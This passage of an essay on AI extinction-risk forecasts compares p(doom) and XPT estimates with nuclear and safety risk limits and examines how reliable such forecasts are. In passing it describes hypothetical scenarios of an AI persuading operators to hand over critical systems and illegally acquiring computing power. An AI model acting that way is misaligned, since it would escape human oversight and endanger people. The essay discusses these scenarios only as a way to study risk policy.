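The two risks are equal when the chance of extinction is a little over 1% per century. The 2016 claim therefore holds only if the chance is well above that level, so it can't persuade anyone who doesn't already believe that.

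### A forecast that passes some limits and fails others

In most of the cases so far, a unit error changed the multiple but not the verdict. The XPT superforecasters' estimate was low enough for such an error to change the verdict too. In October 2022, their median probability that AI would cause human extinction by the end of 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million.

The one-in-a-million forecast covers about 8.2 years, so the yearly risk is about 1 in 8.2 million. This is well inside HSE's broadly acceptable region, which lies below its lower boundary of one in a million per year. Comparing the forecast directly with that boundary would wrongly place the risk exactly on it.

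| Limit | Value per year | Superforecasters' risk to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, upper boundary for the public | 1 in 10,000 | about 820 times below |
| ONR, upper level for accidents that kill 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | about 80 times below |
| HSE, broadly acceptable | 1 in a million | about 8 times below |
| ONR, lower level for accidents that kill 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | about 1.2 times above |
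| Russell, looser limit | 1 in 100 million | about 12 times above |
| Russell, stricter limit | 1 in a billion | about 120 times above |
| Kent | 1 in a million billion | about 120 million times above |

A campaigner could use the last three rows to argue that the superforecasters don't consider AI safe enough. That argument is stronger than the opposite one, which a company could make from the first three rows, because even a yearly risk of 1 in 8.2 million to each of eight billion people amounts to nearly 1,000 expected deaths a year.

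The forecast is so close to the ONR's lower level that rounding could change which side of it the risk falls on. If the superforecasters' median was rounded to the nearest 0.0001%, the yearly risk could be anywhere from 1 in 16 million, which is below that level, to 1 in 5.5 million, which is above it.

Whether a risk meets Russell's limit can depend on whether the limit is applied per year or per release. If companies release 30 major models a year and the yearly risk is spread evenly among them, each release carries a risk of about 1 in 250 million. A company that applied the limit of 1 in 100 million to each release would conclude that every model passes, even though the industry's total risk is 12 times Russell's yearly limit.

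The choice of period matters just as much. The same superforecasters gave a 0.03% chance of extinction by 2050, which implies an average risk of about 1 in 67,000 a year between 2031 and 2050, or 15 times HSE's lower boundary. Someone could use the 2030 forecast to argue that the risk is broadly acceptable, but by the same forecasters' estimates, that stops being true in the 2030s.

### A checklist for comparing an estimate with a limit

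1. Find the speaker's own words, and take the event, the period and any condition from there instead of from a headline.
2. Check that the number is somebody's estimate and not an assumption in a model.
3. If the estimate assumes AGI or superintelligence, multiply it by the chance that somebody builds it within the period.
4. Convert the result to a yearly rate before dividing by a yearly limit. If the speaker gave no period, try ten years and a hundred.
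5. Find out whether the limit applies to one person, one site, one flight-hour, one release or the whole world.
6. Use a limit on individual risk only to show that an extinction risk is too high, never to show that it is low enough.
7. Repeat the comparison with another reasonable period and another reasonable limit. If the verdict changes, state which ones you used.

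## Whether the estimates are reliable enough to convert

The conversions so far take the original estimate as given. If someone said 10% only because it sounded about right, the yearly rate calculated from it has no better basis, even if the arithmetic is correct.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument about every AI extinction probability cited in the policy debate. They accept such forecasts as an academic exercise or for private use by companies, but object to governments using them, because a government that limits people's freedom owes the public a reason, and a probability alone isn't a reason. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, anyone would ask for evidence before taking the forecast seriously.

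### Past cases, theory and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability: past cases, theory and personal judgement. They think none of these works for AI extinction.

A car insurer predicts a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and a different choice of similar drivers might change the answer by 20%. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have used comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Freitas-Groff's study supports them to some extent, since its estimate of the ten-year risk changed almost 150-fold depending on the method of averaging such cases.

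A good enough theory can replace past cases, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to assume that a human-level machine needs about as many computations as a brain. This is much less certain, and it could only help predict when such a machine will arrive, not whether people would lose control of it.

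The only remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least 100 times lower. Their written reasons were mostly stories rather than models. In one story, AI persuades the operators of critical systems to hand over control, and in another it looks for resources in space and leaves people alone.

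### Whether a good record would help

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record reveals almost nothing about their accuracy on very small probabilities, which would make it a poor guide for governments deciding whose estimates to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event in a test, with those probabilities ranging evenly from 0 to 1. One always reports the true probability, and the other does too, except when it is below 1%, in which case they report 1%. The two would score almost equally well on the test, but the second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000.

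Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and the penalty for exaggerating such a probability is tiny. Showing that a forecaster who gets these probabilities right is better than one who exaggerates them would therefore take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another. The first rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to overestimate small probabilities.

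These numbers are so large because the probabilities are spread evenly. A test of only rare events would be far shorter. If a forecaster correctly gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, there is only about a 5% chance that none happens, so 300 non-events are good evidence that 1% was too high. The same check takes about 30,000 events for a forecast of 1 in 10,000, and about three million for a forecast of 1 in a million.

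A track record can therefore show that someone exaggerates rare risks in general, but not whether they exaggerate the risk from AI, because nothing in the test would resemble that risk.

### Evidence that fits both theories

A more mathematical objection would apply even to a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power. On this view, an event has a single correct probability only if the evidence forces people who start from different reasonable theories to similar answers. Observations of AI may not force this agreement the way observations of asteroids do.

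Suppose one person starts with a 50% probability that the first superintelligence will kill everyone, and another starts with 1%. Both expect AI to keep improving, and neither expects a catastrophe before superintelligence exists. Another year of progress without a catastrophe is then equally likely whether or not the first superintelligence will kill everyone, so by Bayes' theorem it doesn't change either person's probability. The first person stays at 50% and the second at 1%, however many such years go by.

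Some evidence could make two forecasters disagree more. If a new model finds thousands of software flaws, one may see it as a dangerous attacker and the other as a useful tool for repairs.

Two people who disagree could settle in advance on an observable event that would come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing power on its own, and on how far that event should move their estimates. Until people agree on such signs, the argument goes, a p(doom) mostly reflects the theory its holder started with.

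The objection is much stronger against the probability that a superintelligence would kill everyone *once it exists* than against a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. People on both sides of the debate already argue from plenty of evidence about algorithms, economics and politics, which seems to answer the objection for part of the estimate. For example, someone who gives a low p(doom) because AGI is far off has made a prediction about progress in AI that could be proved wrong within a few years. There is no comparable test yet for the conditional probability.

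### How a conversion can mislead

Risk limits in nuclear power and aviation apply to industries that have accident records and can test components until they break, whereas a p(doom) is a degree of belief. After conversion, both are stated per year, and 1.05% a year looks more like a measurement than 10% does, even though the extra digits come only from the formula.

If Paul Christiano's day-to-day answers of 50%, 66% and 33% covered ten years, they would convert to yearly rates of about 7%, 11% and 4%. Reporting only the first answer, as "6.9% a year", would hide nearly all of that variation. It is safer to round the result to a single digit and still call it a judgement.

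A conversion can also make a risk look trivial. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which bewildered experts. If her 15% covered a century, the yearly figure would be about 0.16%, which sounds even smaller. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then convert back.

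However, people will compare 10% with one in a million even if the estimates aren't converted, and they will then get the units wrong as well.

Harford doubts that exchanging these numbers is a good way to begin a decision. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's method for making vague forecasts testable is to define the outcome, set a deadline and wait, which works badly if the outcome is everyone's death. Hubinger's estimate has a deadline, but nobody would be left to score it if the forecast came true. Survival wouldn't show that the estimate was wrong either, because Hubinger gave survival a probability of up to 90%.

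Even an accurate estimate may not help. Harford retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but didn't think seriously about whether mainframes or laptops would supply it. Similarly, a regulator who knew that the risk from AI was 1% a year still wouldn't know whether to restrict training, release or military use.

Harford does see an advantage in AIRO's questions about smaller AI disasters. People can observe smaller disasters, which might reveal something about larger ones, much as small asteroid impacts do. But small impacts are informative about large ones because one physical relationship covers impacts of every size, and nobody has found an equivalent for AI.

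### Belief and Plausibility instead of a probability

Lohn would still ask experts for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers separate randomness from ignorance, which a single probability combines.

Lohn explains this with a six-sided die. Somebody has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

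- **Belief** in a star is the share of the die that certainly supports it, which is 1/6.
- **Plausibility** is whatever the evidence doesn't rule out. Two sides are certainly blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6.
- The gap between them, 3/6, is ignorance.

Lohn gives 1/3 as a reasonable probability, assuming the unseen sides are like the seen ones. But someone who gave each unseen side an even chance of having a star would get 5/12, or about 42%, and the three visible sides don't show which method is right.

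The same method describes a catastrophe with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. To get a probability, Lohn divides the first number by the sum of the first two. The table uses invented figures to show how two experts with very different knowledge could both say 10% for the next ten years.

| Expert | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
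|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mostly ignorant | 0.0005 | 0.0045 | 0.995 | 10% | 0.05% | 99.55% |

The constant-rate formula turns both answers into 1.05% a year and loses the difference.

Lohn doesn't propose a numerical limit to replace "one in a million per year", but Belief and Plausibility could support a rule with three outcomes, like HSE's three regions. Over ten years, HSE's boundaries for the public come to about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. A regulator could forbid an activity if Belief in a catastrophe within ten years was above 1 in 1,000, permit it if Plausibility was below 1 in 100,000, and demand more evidence otherwise.

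The well-informed expert's answer would lead to a ban, because a Belief of 10% is far above 1 in 1,000. The ignorant expert's wouldn't, because 0.05% is only 1 in 2,000. But a Plausibility of 99.55% is far too high for permission, so the regulator would ask for more evidence. The rule would still need to specify the event and period. It would also need to specify whether a company may carry on while it gathers the evidence, which could matter more than the limits.

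Combining several experts is harder. Lohn takes two who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they are simply ignorant about the rest, the combined Belief is 32%, because each adds some evidence for a catastrophe and neither has any against it:

1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 0.32

If the rest is evidence *against* a catastrophe, the experts partly contradict each other. A standard method called Dempster's rule keeps only the cases in which they agree. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The combined Belief is then

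0.03 / (0.03 + 0.68) = 0.042, or about 4%

Another method, Yager's rule, counts the contradictions as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

Lohn admits that the choice of rule can produce strange and varied results, and that experts have had less practice with these measures than with probabilities. Experts can express their ignorance better with this method than with a single percentage, but using it doesn't make up for the missing evidence.

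### Expert judgement in nuclear regulation

Nuclear regulators also use expert judgement when they lack failure data. In 2008, the NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* estimated how often reactor pipes break badly enough to lose cooling water. Small breaks had occurred, but none in the five larger size categories.

Twelve experts took part after being trained to give numerical judgements and avoid common biases. They split the problem into parts, such as types of pipe and causes of cracking, and compared each part with a well-defined base case. For every answer, they gave low, middle and high values, with reasons. The analysts then widened the ranges of experts who seemed overconfident.

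The experts mostly agreed about what causes breaks, but their estimates of how often breaks occur differed by several orders of magnitude. For some break sizes, the uncertainty from this disagreement alone spanned a factor of up to 1,000. The method of averaging the estimates affected the group's answer more than any other choice the analysts tested. The NRC therefore declined to recommend one set of figures for every purpose, and its staff considered the whole range of results when choosing a pipe size for a proposed safety rule.

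Estimates of earthquake hazard had a similar problem. According to *Recommendations for probabilistic seismic hazard analysis*, experts interpreted uncertain geological data differently, so they disagreed about how much shaking a site's design should allow for. In response, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US Department of Energy and an industry research institute sponsored a seven-member committee to recommend a formal method.

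NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) sets out the regulator's current rules of practice. Experts should represent the range of views in their field, speak for themselves instead of their employers, disclose conflicts of interest, see the same data and have their judgements challenged. Even then, the guidance warns that "elicitation is not a substitute for data".

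A percentage given in an interview or a social media post meets almost none of these conditions. The XPT met several of them.

The pipe study is a good precedent for estimating the likelihood of something that has never happened, and for using the estimates even when they differ a thousandfold. But its experts had records of cracks and small leaks, and physical models of how metal breaks. Forecasters of AI extinction have no data or models as closely related to the event.

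People also act on subjective probabilities outside regulation. A single company can't go bankrupt often enough to give a frequency, yet its share price reflects investors' guesses about its chances of bankruptcy, and other people make decisions based on that price. This is a good answer to the view that subjective probabilities are never good enough to use. It is a weaker answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, who say they object to the evidence for these particular forecasts, not to using subjective probabilities in principle. Investors can check their guesses against other companies' bankruptcies, and they lose money when they guess badly, but forecasters of extinction get neither kind of correction.

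### What forecasting records show

Forecasters do have a record on shorter-term questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the XPT's participants on the first 38 of 172 questions to be settled. Across four AI benchmarks, experts had given the results that AI achieved an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters had given them 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

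These misses give some reason to raise the superforecasters' 2022 estimates of extinction risk, which were low partly because the forecasters doubted that AGI would arrive. They don't show that the experts were right about the danger. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Participants' accuracy also did not correlate significantly with their views on existential risk.

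Some of the answers were careless. One participant recalled forecasters who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. The formula for the rate between two dates would turn 3% by 2030 and 1% by 2050 into a negative rate, about −0.1% a year. The participant didn't know whether the organisers had removed such answers. A few such answers would barely move a median, but they are a reason to check individual forecasts before converting them.

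The record of AI forecasters like those in AIRO is improving fast. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The ForecastBench test includes questions about economic data and questions from prediction markets. Systems first appear on its main leaderboard 50 days after they submit forecasts, which is a much shorter period than a forecast for 2050 covers.

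*Not So Fast*, a response by Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasts to clients, objects that the human scores date from 2024 and come from people working largely alone. It adds that one earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices the model was shown, so the model may have copied them.

Even in a separate contest with up-to-date human forecasts, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points.

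That skill may not carry over to AI risk. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes a test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does. He also notes that the best human and AI forecasters keep underestimating progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI has since done so. An estimate of doom that depends on superintelligence requires both answering conditional questions and forecasting AI progress.

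### How wrong would 10% have to be?

Someone could accept all these doubts and still argue that they don't matter, because 10% is so far above any limit. A limit of one in a million per year is about 1 in 100,000 over ten years, or 0.001%. A 10% estimate for that period would have to be 10,000 times too high for the true risk to meet the limit. The table gives the corresponding factor for other forecasts of AI-caused extinction.

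| Forecast | Times too high to meet 1 in a million a year | Times too high to meet 1 in 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in ten years | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| XPT AI experts: 3% by 2100 | about 390 | about 4 |
| XPT superforecasters: 0.38% by 2100 | about 50 | already meets it |
| XPT superforecasters: 0.0001% by 2030 | already meets it | already meets it |

For the 10% estimate, the argument holds against anyone who thinks the number is rough but somewhat informative. Suppose a critic is 99% sure that the true risk is zero but allows a 1% chance that the estimate is right. The critic's estimate is then 0.1% over ten years, still about 100 times the limit. To get down to the limit, the critic would have to be 99.99% sure that the risk is zero.

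Few critics claim that much confidence. Narayanan and Kapoor say Khan's 15% is about a thousand times what they would comfortably call techno-optimist. That implies a techno-optimist p(doom) of around 0.015%, which is 15 times the limit if the estimate covers ten years.

The argument begs the question against someone who thinks the number has no basis at all. If the imaginary aliens were certain to kill everyone, an estimated 80% chance of a landing within ten years would have to be 80,000 times too high for the true risk to meet the limit. That margin is eight times the one for AI, yet nobody would prepare for an invasion because of it. The margin comes entirely from the announced number. Giving the announcement a 1% chance of being right is another guess, and anyone who did this for every alarming claim could be led to ban almost anything.

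The public's median answers to two versions of one question about extinction differed by a factor of 750,000, so errors of this size are also possible. The size of the gap can therefore support a decision only if there is another reason to take the danger seriously, such as a convincing account of how AI could escape human control.

Without such a reason, what a government should do depends on who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on people who want to restrict AI, and recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that because the risk is uncertain, the policies should also help if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event.

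Nuclear regulators require the operator to show that a plant is safe enough to run. If nobody can estimate the risk from AI, nobody can show whether it exceeds one in a million per year. A company could then train its next model if the regulator needed proof of danger to stop it, but not if the company had to prove that doing so was safe.
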